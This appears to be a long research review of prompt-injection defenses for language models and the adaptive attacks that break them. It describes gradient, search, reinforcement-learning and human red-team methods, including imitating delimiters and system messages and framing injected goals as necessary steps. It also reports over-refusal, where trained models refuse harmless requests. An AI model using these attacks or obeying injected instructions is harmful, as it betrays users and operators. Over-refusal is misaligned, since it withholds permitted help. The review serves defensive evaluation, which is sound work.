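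The researchers measured attack success value, which rates how well the model completed the injected task from 0 to 1. GCG scored 0.80 and 0.88 on the two benchmarks against StruQ, and 0.24 and 0.72 against SecAlign. The researchers then adapted the attack by imitating the reserved delimiters with text that the filter allows. This raised the scores to 1.00 on both benchmarks against StruQ, and to 0.46 and 0.88 against SecAlign. When the StruQ developers tried imitation delimiters without optimizing the text around them, the attacks almost never succeeded.

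Jia and colleagues also dispute the claim that the defenses preserve the quality of ordinary answers. The developers had a language model compare their defended models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Against this weak baseline, the original Llama 3 8B Instruct won 85.4% of comparisons and the SecAlign version 85.9%. But when Jia and colleagues compared the defended models with the original Llama, SecAlign won only 36.4% and StruQ 21.6%. On multiple-choice questions, the original model scored 0.45, StruQ 0.35 and SecAlign 0.34. The SecAlign paper reports a loss of 2 to 3 points on similar questions, though for defenses applied to different starting models.

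Pandya and colleagues kept the developers' single injected instruction but changed the search. They first search for text that makes the most influential attention heads concentrate on the injected instruction, then use that text as the starting point for ordinary GCG. They reasoned that a model attending only to the attacker's instruction would have nothing else to follow. The attacker needs the weights and is assumed to know the full prompt.

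Against StruQ, ordinary GCG broke 23 of 40 examples on Llama 3 (about 58%) and 28 of 40 on Mistral (70%). The attention-based search broke 8 more on Llama 3 and 10 more on Mistral. SecAlign was harder to break, and the attack success rate depended on how much text the attacker could add. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Added tokens | Llama 3 8B Instruct: GCG / attention-based | Mistral 7B Instruct: GCG / attention-based |
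|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5 / 20 | 32.5 / 75 |
| 25 | 32.5 / 57.5 | 57.5 / 77.5 |
| 30 | 35 / 60 | 60 / 80 |
| 35 | 45 / 72.5 | 70 / 82.5 |

At the original length of 20 tokens, the new method's advantage was only three examples out of 40 on Llama but much larger on Mistral. Extra tokens helped ordinary GCG too, which suggests that SecAlign's near-zero attack success rates depended partly on a tight token limit. Part of the improvement may come from position, because the extra tokens went before the injected instruction and the original 20 went after it. Pandya and colleagues argue that real attackers face no such limit, since a web page or an email can hold far more text, and that developers should report how attack success grows with the length of the attack.

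Yang and colleagues also kept the single injected instruction in their main test, but gave the search a better starting point. Training changes a model gradually, and developers routinely save copies of it, called checkpoints, during the process. The researchers started with an early checkpoint that was still easy to attack. They used the text that worked on it to start the search on the next checkpoint, and repeated this up to the finished model. Each step required only a small adjustment to the text, whereas a search that starts on the finished model has to find the whole solution at once.

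They trained StruQ and SecAlign versions of instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 1.5B, and attacked 50 examples on each. The checkpoint method's success rate reached 100% on the most vulnerable StruQ model and 96% on the most vulnerable SecAlign model. Ordinary GCG succeeded 6% of the time on the SecAlign version of Llama, and only slightly more often when given as many steps as the checkpoint method had used in total, so extra computing doesn't explain the gap. On 20 examples that each had a different injected task, the checkpoint method succeeded 80% of the time and ordinary GCG 15%.

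### Why the numbers differ

The clearest comparison is for Llama 3 8B Instruct with SecAlign. Four teams attacked it with ordinary GCG, and their success rates ranged from 0 to 72%.

| Study | Injected task | Cases | GCG | Strongest optimized attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (SecAlign) | print one word | 208 | 0 | 8 |
| Yang and colleagues | print one word | 50 | 6 | up to 96 across three models |
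| Pandya and colleagues | print one word | 40 | 12.5 | 20, or 72.5 with more added text |
| Jia and colleagues | various language tasks | 50 | 24 | 46 |
| Jia and colleagues | multiple-choice questions | 25 | 72 | 88 |

For printing one word, the difference between 6% of 50 cases (three successes) and 12.5% of 40 (five successes) could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues also trained their own copy of the defended model. Pandya and colleagues started each search from random text, whereas the developers always started from the same string.

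Jia and colleagues' higher numbers probably reflect the task as well as the defense. The developers count a success only if the reply begins with the requested word, which the model would otherwise almost never write. In a multiple-choice test, the attacker's target may be a single letter that is also a possible answer to the original question. Jia and colleagues exclude cases where the original and injected tasks have the same correct answer, but a model can still ignore the injection, get the original question wrong and happen to give the attacker's letter. Optimization makes this more likely because it raises the probability of that letter whether or not the model follows the injection. Some of the 72% may therefore be induced mistakes rather than obedience to the injected instruction. Such mistakes would still matter to an operator because they let an attacker choose the model's answer,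 but they are a different failure from the one in the other studies.

The sample is also small. Eighteen successes in 25 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 52 to 86%. On the language tasks, some scores measure overlap with a reference text, so the attack success value isn't strictly a success rate.

The highest numbers in the last column come from attackers with different advantages. Jia and colleagues' attacker knew how the defense marks its sections, Pandya and colleagues' could add more text, and Yang and colleagues' had the training checkpoints. The three methods can't be ranked by these percentages because nobody has run them on the same cases with the same budget.

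Ordinary GCG succeeded less often against SecAlign than against StruQ in every re-test, so training against the undesired answer seems to help. However, the re-tests did not reproduce the near-zero success rate.

A similar disagreement can arise without access to weights, as it did in tests of GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained on the instruction hierarchy. Jia and colleagues attacked the model with a fixed combination of handwritten tricks, which scored 0.68 on OpenPromptInjection and 0.75 on MMLU-PI. The SecAlign developers had reported 1% for a simpler handwritten attack on the same model, with the original instruction in the user message and the untrusted text in a tool's output. Jia and colleagues define a prompt as the instruction and the data joined together, so they may have sent both in one user message. If so, no role boundary separated the instruction from the untrusted text,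 and the high scores are better evidence about a common way of building applications than about the trained hierarchy.

### Whether real attackers have this access

The main objection to all three re-tests is that someone who plants an instruction in a web page usually can't read the weights of the model that will process it. The SecAlign paper makes this point about its own evaluation, which also gave the attacker the weights. Optimized attacks also need over 100 times as much computing as handwritten ones, by the StruQ paper's estimate, and GCG took more than half an hour per example in the SecAlign tests. An attacker would also need to know the rest of the prompt to tailor the text to it, and Pandya and colleagues concede that assuming full knowledge of it is often unrealistic. Attackers are even less likely to have access to training checkpoints.

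This objection is much weaker for models with published weights. Anyone can download the released StruQ and SecAlign models and search them for weaknesses, and a company that deploys one can't take the weights back. Attackers don't need the real checkpoints either. Yang and colleagues made substitutes by blending the weights of the original Llama model with those of its SecAlign version in different proportions. Attacks using this series of intermediate models succeeded on 18 of 20 examples. The attacker needs both sets of weights, but the original model's weights are often already public.

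An attack may also transfer, meaning that text optimized on one model works on another. The text has to work on many prompts, since the attacker won't know the victim's. Yang and colleagues optimized a single piece of text on 10 prompts for their SecAlign version of Llama 3. It succeeded on 75.3% of 198 other prompts, while text produced by ordinary GCG succeeded on none of them. Their text also succeeded 63.9% of the time on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, a later release built on Llama 3.1 with an improved form of the defense, even though they had not used that model's weights in the attack.

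Text optimized on the Mistral and Qwen models never worked on Meta SecAlign. The attacker therefore needs a model closely related to the target, which is easy to find for a defended Llama model and perhaps impossible for a closed model with no public relatives. The 63.9% success rate is also for attacks that request one fixed word. Success was lower on a more varied set of prompts even when the text was optimized and tested on the same model, so the rate for a useful attack, such as one that sends private data to a stranger, could be quite different.

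The remaining argument for these tests is that they don't need to resemble real attacks. Yang and colleagues compare them to the principle in cryptography that designers should assume the enemy knows everything about a system except the key. Future attackers may find better methods that developers can't yet test against, and giving today's search extra information approximates a stronger search. The developer already has the checkpoints, and the researchers estimate that the audit takes about as many resources as a standard evaluation. They also note that other teams have since broken these defenses with attacks that don't depend on training checkpoints.

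This argument is a persuasive reason to run the test, but a pass is more informative than a failure. A developer whose model withstands an attacker with the weights and checkpoints has good grounds to expect it to withstand weaker attackers using similar methods. A failure shows that a weakness exists but not how soon someone without that access would find it, so a 96% success rate in an audit is not an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

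The evidence is more indirect for closed models such as OpenAI's. Their training shares a principle with StruQ and SecAlign, so there is reason to doubt any claim of near immunity based on fixed attacks. But the models in these experiments have at most 8 billion parameters, and their defensive training used one public collection of simple instructions. A larger model with broader training might be much harder to break.

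## Attacks found by reinforcement learning, search and human contestants

An attacker without the weights can't compute gradients and must learn from the model's responses, but such attacks have still broken the same defenses. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The team of 14 included Chawin Sitawarin, who had co-written StruQ, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

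### Four kinds of attack with a common loop

The paper defines three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights. A black-box attacker with scores sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible tokens, and a black-box attacker without scores sees only the model's output. Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power at every level because they want to know whether anyone can break a defense, not how much effort it takes.

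All their attacks repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores them by how the defended model responds, selects the most promising ones, and uses them to update how it produces the next batch. The four families of attack carry out these steps differently:

- Gradient-based attacks work like GCG. The researchers consider them unreliable on language models and used them against only one defense.
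- In reinforcement learning, the researchers train a language model to write attacks that score well.
- In search, the attacking model's weights stay fixed. It rewrites the better attempts from a growing pool, and a second model rates each result from 1 to 10, since a plain "failed" wouldn't show which attempts came close.
- In human red-teaming, people do all four steps themselves.

Three of the 12 defenses (StruQ, Meta SecAlign and Circuit Breakers) train the model, and the other nine add prompts, filters or hidden checks around a model. Circuit Breakers is a jailbreak defense, and the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against it 100% of the time.

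### Meta SecAlign and AgentDojo

Earlier tests of SecAlign used small models that answer questions about a piece of text. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of training to Llama 3.3 70B, which is capable enough to work as an agent. The application puts untrusted text under a separate "input" role, and the model learns to ignore any instructions there.

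The larger model succeeded on only 6.2% of ordinary agent tasks when trained with the original SecAlign recipe. That recipe always placed the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, sometimes including the user's own request. The new recipe puts about half of the injections at the beginning and uses the model's own earlier answers as training targets. With it, the success rate was 84.5%.

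Those tasks come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an assistant with access to email, a calendar, bank accounts, travel bookings and workplace chat. The original paper, *AgentDojo* (2024), describes 97 tasks and 629 security cases. In a typical case, the user wants a summary of unread emails, and one of the emails contains an order to send private data to a stranger. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, a program then checks the simulated accounts for signs that the attack worked, such as a transfer of money, so an agent that talks about obeying but does nothing counts as safe.

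AgentDojo comes with a fixed set of attacks, which its creators described as relatively simple. These attacks succeeded 14.7% of the time against the original Llama model and 1.9% of the time against Meta SecAlign.

### Results against the trained defenses

Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to attack StruQ, with the same kind of goal its developers had used, which was to make the model print a fixed phrase. The attack succeeded in every case they tested. It was scored on the probability of the target phrase, so the attacker needed access to the model's probabilities but not its weights. At one stage, the attacking model learned to raise its score just by repeating a string until the target model echoed it. The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand to exclude such tricks.

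The search attack on Meta SecAlign covered 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 queries per case. The table compares Meta SecAlign with three models that had no added defense. The last column shows the median number of queries before the first success, excluding cases where the search failed.

| Model | Fixed attack (%) | Search (%) | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35 | 100 | 14 |
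| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5 | 96 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 100 | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 | 75 | 58 |

The first two rows show the effect of the training, since Meta SecAlign is a trained version of that Llama model. Training cut the success rate of the fixed attack by 30 points but that of the search by only 4, or about three cases out of 80. Nasr and colleagues conclude that it provides "essentially no protection" against adaptive attackers. That is roughly right about whether an attack eventually succeeds, but the typical successful attack needed over twice as many queries after training.

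GPT-5 Mini resisted the attacks best. OpenAI trains its models on an instruction hierarchy, which may have helped, but there is no version without that training to compare it with. The fixed attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini, which was a poor predictor of the 75% success rate that search achieved.

In most of its attempts against the trained defenses, the reinforcement-learning attacker imitated system-level messages. The training should have made this ineffective, because text in the data section has no authority, whatever it looks like. The result fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer who is speaking largely from style. Other successful attacks presented the attacker's goal as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. These attacks don't necessarily need to imitate anyone, since a helpful agent has a reason to take the step anyway.

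### The human contest

The researchers also ran an online contest with over 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. Contestants wrote a text, watched how the agent responded, and revised it. Shorter attacks earned more points. Contestants beat every challenge without being told the models' names or whether a defense was running.

On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, people succeeded in all of them and the search in 69%. The scenarios cover several kinds of defense, so the comparison isn't specific to trained models.

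The human figure counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, so it rises with the number of participants, just as one attacker's success rate rises with more attempts. If 100 people each have an independent 5% chance, at least one succeeds about 99.4% of the time, so the collective rate can be near 100% even if most individuals fail. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two. Single submissions succeeded much less often. Against GPT-5 Mini with various added defenses, between 0.2% and 1.3% worked.

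The collective rate is more relevant to a company whose product is open to the public, because many strangers can attack it and a single success may do harm. But it overstates the danger from any one attacker. It also makes the search look weaker than it was, because the search ran only once per scenario while many contestants worked independently. Nasr and colleagues expect that repeated runs would have improved the search's results considerably.

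Automated attack methods have particular difficulty with agents. Chen, Zhang and Tramer point out in *Learning to Inject* that an injection must trigger a specific action with the right details, which random attempts almost never do. As a result, an algorithm that sees only success or failure has almost nothing to learn from at first.

### Training an attacker against commercial models

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, got around this difficulty by training an attacking model on an easy target and a well-defended one at the same time. The easy target provided early successes, and some of what worked on it also worked on the well-defended one. Arman Zharmagambetov and Chuan Guo, both on the team, had helped develop Meta SecAlign.

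The attacker needed only black-box access and learned from whether the target took the desired action. The researchers tested the attacker on 100 new cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark that gives the agent only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants it to use. The table compares the better of two handwritten attacks with the trained attacker. Rates are in percent, apparently for a single attempt per case.

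| Target | Handwritten | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Meta SecAlign 8B | 3 | 98 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 1 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 98 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 | 92 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 83 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 77 |

The paper's text claims a success rate of at least 80% on every target, but its results for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet are lower. The trained attacker still succeeded far more often than the handwritten attacks. It also did far better than GCG, which used the weights of the two Meta SecAlign models and succeeded against them only 21% and 5% of the time. Access to gradients evidently isn't the most important advantage an attacker can have.

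Attacks transferred well between some models and hardly at all between others. An attacker trained on the 8B version of Meta SecAlign succeeded 99% of the time on the 70B version, but 11% on GPT-4o and never on GPT-5. One trained on GPT-5 Mini also never succeeded on GPT-5, even though the same company developed both models. Anyone attacking GPT-5 would probably have needed to train on GPT-5 itself, which would take about 100,000 queries with the paper's training schedule. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a provider might notice and ban the account.

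InjecAgent favors the attacker because the agent has so few tools to choose from. On AgentDojo, where the agent has many, the trained attacker succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 21% and 12% for the better of the fixed attacks. These rates are high relative to what the agents could do. When the researchers gave the same instructions as ordinary user requests, GPT-4o completed only 63% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, so many of the attacks may have failed because the agent was unable to do what the attacker wanted.

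### Why fixed attack sets mislead

Nasr and colleagues argue that such gaps are predictable, because fixed sets contain attacks that worked on earlier models and developers often train on similar examples. A defense trained to detect those attacks may miss a new one.

Research on image classifiers followed the same pattern about a decade earlier. Slightly altering an image can make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers published many defenses, often at leading conferences, and others repeatedly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. Training classifiers on altered images prepared in advance didn't hold up either. Meaningful robustness came from searching for new alterations against the current model throughout training, but it covered only the kinds of alteration used in the search.

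The comparison with images is good evidence that training on fixed examples tends to fail, but surviving an automated attack is weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier. Algorithms that need little compute find harmful image alterations better than people do, so a classifier that withstands them has passed a demanding test. Skilled people are still better than algorithms at finding attacks on language models.

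Fixed sets still have some value. In Nasr and colleagues' results for four models without add-on defenses, the fixed attack seems to have shown which models were weaker, though it was badly misleading about how safe the stronger ones were. GPT-5 Mini did best against both the fixed attack and the search, Meta SecAlign came second against both, and the other two did worst. This doesn't match the paper's statement that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break, but with only four models the consistent ranking may be luck.

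### Whether the attack budget is realistic

Almost any defense will break with enough effort, so how much a 96% success rate matters to ordinary users depends on how much effort the attack takes. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense isn't secure if a day of computing on ordinary hardware defeats it. Their measurements are stronger evidence that the attacks are practical. Half of the successful searches against Meta SecAlign needed 37 queries or fewer, and the search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200, which a single determined person could easily run.

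The assumption about feedback favors the attacker more than the assumption about budget. The search uses the user's task and the agent's response to each attempt. Someone who emails a company's internal assistant normally sees neither. If the company uses a widely available product, they could practice on their own copy, but they would still have to guess the user's task. The results are therefore most realistic for common tasks done by agents that anyone can buy or download.

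The attacker's query budget makes a large difference for stronger models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that 13% of attacks on Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model it tested, succeeded when the attacker had 150 queries and 34% succeeded at the full budget, so a developer could truthfully report either rate.

### Whether the results are comparable

Nasr and colleagues concede that their attack success rates aren't comparable across defenses, because they tested each defense on benchmarks suited to it, with whichever attack they thought most likely to work. The 100% rate against StruQ and the 96% rate against Meta SecAlign come from different tasks and attacks, so they don't show that Meta SecAlign is the stronger defense.

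This matters little for the paper's main claim, which is that each defense is much weaker than its developers' tests suggested. That claim requires only a before-and-after comparison for each defense. It would matter for a claim that training works no better than adding a warning to the prompt. The AgentDojo results are more useful for judging that claim, since every model there faced the same search on the same 80 cases.

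The attacks were also hard to reproduce because the team did not release its code. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* mentions the lack of reproducible implementations as a general obstacle to comparing adaptive attacks.

### The developers' reply

In the 2026 revision of their Meta SecAlign paper, Chen and colleagues accept the result, writing that the model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks and that prompt injection is not solved.

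Several of the same researchers then tried to fix the problem in *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026). The first of their two changes follows the lesson from image classifiers. They search for strong injections against the current model during training, with up to 240 attempts per example, instead of training on simple ones written in advance.

The second change is to the loss. SecAlign's loss measures how far the model has moved from the undefended model's response to the injected input. But the undefended model tends to obey injections, so the loss partly holds the trained model back. SecPO compares it with how the undefended model would have responded to the clean input $x_{\text{clean}}$, without the injection:

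$$\Delta_{\text{SecPO}}(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{inj}}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

The rest of the loss is the same. The change puts more weight on examples in which the injection misled the undefended model. Each example's influence on training is proportional to a weight, $\sigma(-m)$, where $m = \beta[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]$. Under the old loss, $m$ starts at zero for every example, which gives a weight of 0.5. Suppose an injection multiplies the likelihood of the undesired answer relative to the desired one by $e^{30}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, $m$ then starts at −3 under the new loss, and the weight is about 0.95. If the injection had no effect on the undefended model, the weight still starts at 0.5.

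The researchers tested both changes on 1,024 instruction-following examples, using a search like the one in *The Attacker Moves Second* and allowing up to 800 attempts per example. The search succeeded on every example against the undefended models. The table gives its success rates, in percent, after training.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Meta SecAlign | 89.1 | 93.7 |
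| With optimized training attacks | 29.2 | 60.9 |
| With optimized attacks and the new loss | 12.3 | 13.3 |

Both changes helped a great deal. The first helped the Qwen model less, possibly because its training reused the attacks found for Llama. On the 80 AgentDojo cases, the search succeeded on 65 against the undefended Qwen model, 63 against the version with Meta SecAlign's training and 7 against the version with SecPO. All three versions also used a simple prompting defense, repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, so training alone doesn't explain SecPO's result. Performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed.

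This is the best evidence so far that training can protect a model against an adaptive attacker, but it comes from the defense's own developers, and skilled human contestants have not yet tested the defense. Sitawarin, a co-author who ran the original search attack, confirmed that the team had reproduced it correctly. Seven successes in 80 cases are compatible with a true success rate of about 4 to 17%. The search attacks in the test also resembled the training attacks, since both came from a language model refining its own attempts. Among the other kinds of attack the team tried, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded against the Qwen model in 1.8% of cases with 10 attempts each. The paper also reports better robustness to GCG and to another attack that uses the model's weights.

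The attacks that still work tend to present an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. On a separate benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task in 75 of 140 successful attacks, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

### Other tests in 2026

Other researchers have also found that adaptive attacks succeed much more often than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defenses on Qwen3 4B with AgentDojo. The average success rate of the strongest attack rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defenses that had done best against fixed attacks, including Meta SecAlign. Those rates are well below 96%, perhaps partly because such a small model can't complete many of the attacker's tasks.

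*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could keep secrets from an attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. With default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, the top scorer on IH-Benchmark's fixed conflicts, revealed every secret within 10 rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 eventually did too. Of the nine defense setups in the study, only a filter in the application's own code held. It checked each answer before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

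## Newer training methods and how far their gains hold

SecPO's developers searched for strong attacks during training, and OpenAI used the same idea to produce the best published evidence that hierarchy training works. In March 2026, OpenAI released a training dataset called IH-Challenge, along with results for GPT-5-Mini-R, a version of GPT-5-Mini trained on it. The trained model did better on most fixed tests, and paid attackers succeeded against it about a third as often as against the original. But an attacker model that kept learning made steady progress against it. Three other recent methods also produced large gains, but their developers measured them only on fixed tests.

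### How IH-Challenge trains a model

Guo and colleagues designed the dataset to avoid three problems. First, if a rule is hard to follow, training may penalize a model for lacking skill rather than for ignoring the ranking of instructions. Second, if another language model does the grading, the model in training can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Third, if the data contain only conflicts, a model can score well by refusing anything that looks suspicious.

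The tasks are therefore deliberately easy. A system message might tell the model to include the word "kiwi", to answer in JSON (a standard data format) or to keep a four-digit PIN secret. Some tasks combine two to six such rules, while others ask for a particular item from a message in a fixed format. A short Python program checks each answer the same way, whatever the lower-ranked message says. A language model writes the tasks, the programs, and sample answers that should pass or fail. The researchers keep a task only if its program sorts the samples correctly, then review it by hand.

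The paper gives examples of grading errors that these programs avoid. In one, the system message specified a lowercase label and a developer message specified a capitalized one. The model correctly answered in lowercase, but a language model acting as judge scored the response as a win for the attacker.

During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails fills in the blank lower-ranked message. It receives the system's rule, writes a message, and revises it based on whether the current version of the defended model follows the rule, up to a fixed number of tries. The defended model then answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning rewards the answers that follow the rule. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder because it revises them against a defended model that is improving.

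The tasks also have to stay easy under attack. Otherwise, the attacker could win by turning a simple counting task into one that involves thousands of words, which would not teach the defended model which instructions take priority.

### Gains on fixed tests

Training raised average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. The table shows some of the paper's individual results, as scores from 0 to 1.

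| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| System over user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer over user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System over developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Tensor Trust, developer over user | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| RealGuardrails, handwritten cases | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| System IFEval | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

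Much of the 10-point average gain comes from tests that resemble the training tasks. The paper lists 12 hierarchy tests with tasks from other sources, and the average gain on those is 5.9 points. If those 12 are among the 16, the remaining four improved by about 22 points on average. Some of the 12 also resemble the training tasks, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge this for Tensor Trust and Gandalf. The gains of 7 to 11 points on RealGuardrails and the conflicts between system and user, which a simple program can't grade, are better evidence that the training generalizes.

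Training did not improve scores on conflicts between system and developer messages, and the paper does not explain why. Ranking system messages above developer messages is meant to keep customers' instructions from overriding OpenAI's own rules. Grading errors may have hidden an improvement, because both of the judge's mistakes shown in the paper involve a developer message that contradicts the system message.

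The largest gain is on the internal injection test, a fixed set of attacks designed to make an agent send malicious emails or do other harm. The gain on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, was only 3 points. The perfect score on the internal test is weak evidence of security, because the original GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack in *The Attacker Moves Second*, yet the adaptive search succeeded against it in most cases.

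The training also made written safety policies more effective. When the system message contained such a policy, unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, although GPT-5-Mini-R's training tasks mostly covered simple matters such as words and formats. If this holds in other applications, an operator could change what a model refuses by editing the policy instead of retraining it.

The training that produced these gains also made GPT-5-Mini-R worse at ordinary conversation. Its chat win rate against o1 fell by 5 points, and its score for response style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Scores on difficult science and mathematics questions hardly changed. Guo and colleagues call these regressions slight, though they occurred even after the team had mixed ordinary tasks into the training to prevent them.

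### Over-refusal as a shortcut

In one group of IH-Challenge tasks, a model fails if it refuses a harmless request that the attacker has rewritten to look as if it conflicts with the system's rule. The request might be for a made-up PIN to use in software testing.

Guo and colleagues measured the effect of these tasks by training another version of the model without them. The table gives average scores in percent, and higher is better in every column.

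| Training tasks | Robustness | Avoiding over-refusal | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 94.1 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 77.3 |
| Without the over-refusal tasks | 95.7 | 83.1 | 97.4 | 61.3 |

The version without these tasks scored better on robustness and safety but was much less helpful. It was also no better at avoiding over-refusal than the original GPT-5-Mini, whose two over-refusal scores in the paper average 85%.

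The over-refusal tasks may not reduce refusals much outside their own format. On tests from a similar distribution, the score rose from 0.79 to 1.00, but on a version of Tensor Trust in which the system message permits the request, it fell from 0.91 to 0.90. The tasks seem to have kept the rest of the training from increasing over-refusal, without making the model more willing to answer in general.

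Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) report a more extreme case in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*. They trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to resolve conflicts between instructions, once with written reasoning before each answer and once without. On a jailbreak test, the version without reasoning complied with 0.15% of harmful requests but responded properly to only 12.8% of harmless ones. With reasoning, the rates were 31.8% and 96.4%. A near-zero attack success rate can therefore come from a model that also fails to respond properly to most harmless requests.

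### Attackers who adapted to GPT-5-Mini-R

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 remote workers in the United States to attack the models and revise their attacks as they went. The workers had varied fields of expertise, and about half had bachelor's degrees. Each worker received ten assignments, and in each one they attacked one of three systems on one of 19 types of task from IH-Challenge.

The payment scheme rewarded effort on hard assignments. Each pairing of a system with a task type had a bounty of $30 per person assigned to it, usually $510 in total, which those who succeeded shared. The only person to find a successful attack could earn the whole bounty, so they had no reason to share the method.

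One of the three systems used a second copy of GPT-5-Mini-R as an output monitor. The monitor processed the conversation and the answer, and the attack failed if the monitor flagged the answer as violating the hierarchy.

| System | Tasks attacked | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 32.84 | 36.2% | 0.015 |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 265 | 52.39 | 11.7% | 0.004 |
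| GPT-5-Mini-R with monitor | 268 | 43.08 | 7.1% | 0.002 |

This is much better evidence than the fixed tests. People made more attempts against the trained model and still succeeded about a third as often. The monitor's additional benefit is less certain, because people succeeded 31 times without it and 19 times with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The table covers 804 assignments, but 127 people with ten each would have had 1,270. Guo and colleagues don't explain the difference. If people abandoned the assignments they found hardest, the published success rates are too high, and the comparison of the three systems is fair only if people did this equally often for each.

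The other adaptive attacker was a GPT-5 model whose safety training the team had undone. They trained it by reinforcement learning on the same tasks with the reward reversed, so it earned a reward whenever GPT-5-Mini-R broke a rule. GPT-5-Mini-R's weights stayed fixed. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate rose gradually during training. With the output monitor in place, the rate was lower on all three groups of tasks tested.

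GPT-5-Mini-R still has weaknesses that a persistent attacker can learn to exploit. The experiment doesn't show how much the defensive training slowed the attacker, because the paper reports no matching run against the original GPT-5-Mini. A developer could also retrain a deployed model in response to new attacks, but this one was fixed during the experiment.

Both adaptive tests used the kinds of task that GPT-5-Mini-R had trained on, such as keeping a PIN secret or avoiding a word. They provide little evidence of how well the model, working as an agent, would resist an injection written specifically for it. The paper's only evidence on that comes from the two fixed injection tests.

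### Estimating the effect of repeated attempts

The workers' results provide a rare check on the formula for repeated attempts, $1-(1-p)^k$. Using the published success rate per attempt as $p$ and the average number of attempts as $k$ gives

$$1-(1-0.015)^{32.84} \approx 0.39$$

for GPT-5-Mini and

$$1-(1-0.004)^{52.39} \approx 0.19$$

for GPT-5-Mini-R. The workers actually broke 36.2% and 11.7% of the tasks. The formula comes close for the original model but overestimates the trained model's failures by more than half.

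Rounding explains only part of the gap. A published rate of 0.004 could be anything from 0.0035 to 0.0045, which gives about 17 to 21%, and the observed 11.7% is well below that range.

The main problem is that the formula assumes every attempt has the same chance of success. If one assignment in ten has a 4% chance per attempt and the others can't be broken, the average chance is still 0.4%, but 52 attempts on each would break about 88% of the vulnerable assignments, or 8.8% of the total. Further successes on an already broken assignment don't add to the number broken.

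Based on the published numbers, successes do seem to have clustered in this way. If 0.004 is the share of all attempts that succeeded, about 56 attempts against GPT-5-Mini-R succeeded, but workers broke only 31 assignments, so some workers must have succeeded more than once on the same assignment.

The number of attempts also varies and may depend on the outcome. People who succeed early can stop, while those who are stuck may keep trying, which raises the average number of attempts without producing many more successes. Attempts aren't independent either, because people learn from their failures. Later attempts could be more likely to succeed, or less likely if someone keeps trying variations of a bad idea.

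These details matter most when estimating the effect of a larger budget. At a constant 0.4% per attempt, at least one of 500 attempts would succeed about 87% of the time. In the example with one vulnerable assignment in ten, the success rate could never exceed 10%. We can't tell from the workers' results which estimate is closer for GPT-5-Mini-R. The attacker model's steady improvement is a reason not to assume a low limit on the success rate, since an attacker that learns can raise $p$.

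### Three other ways to build the training data

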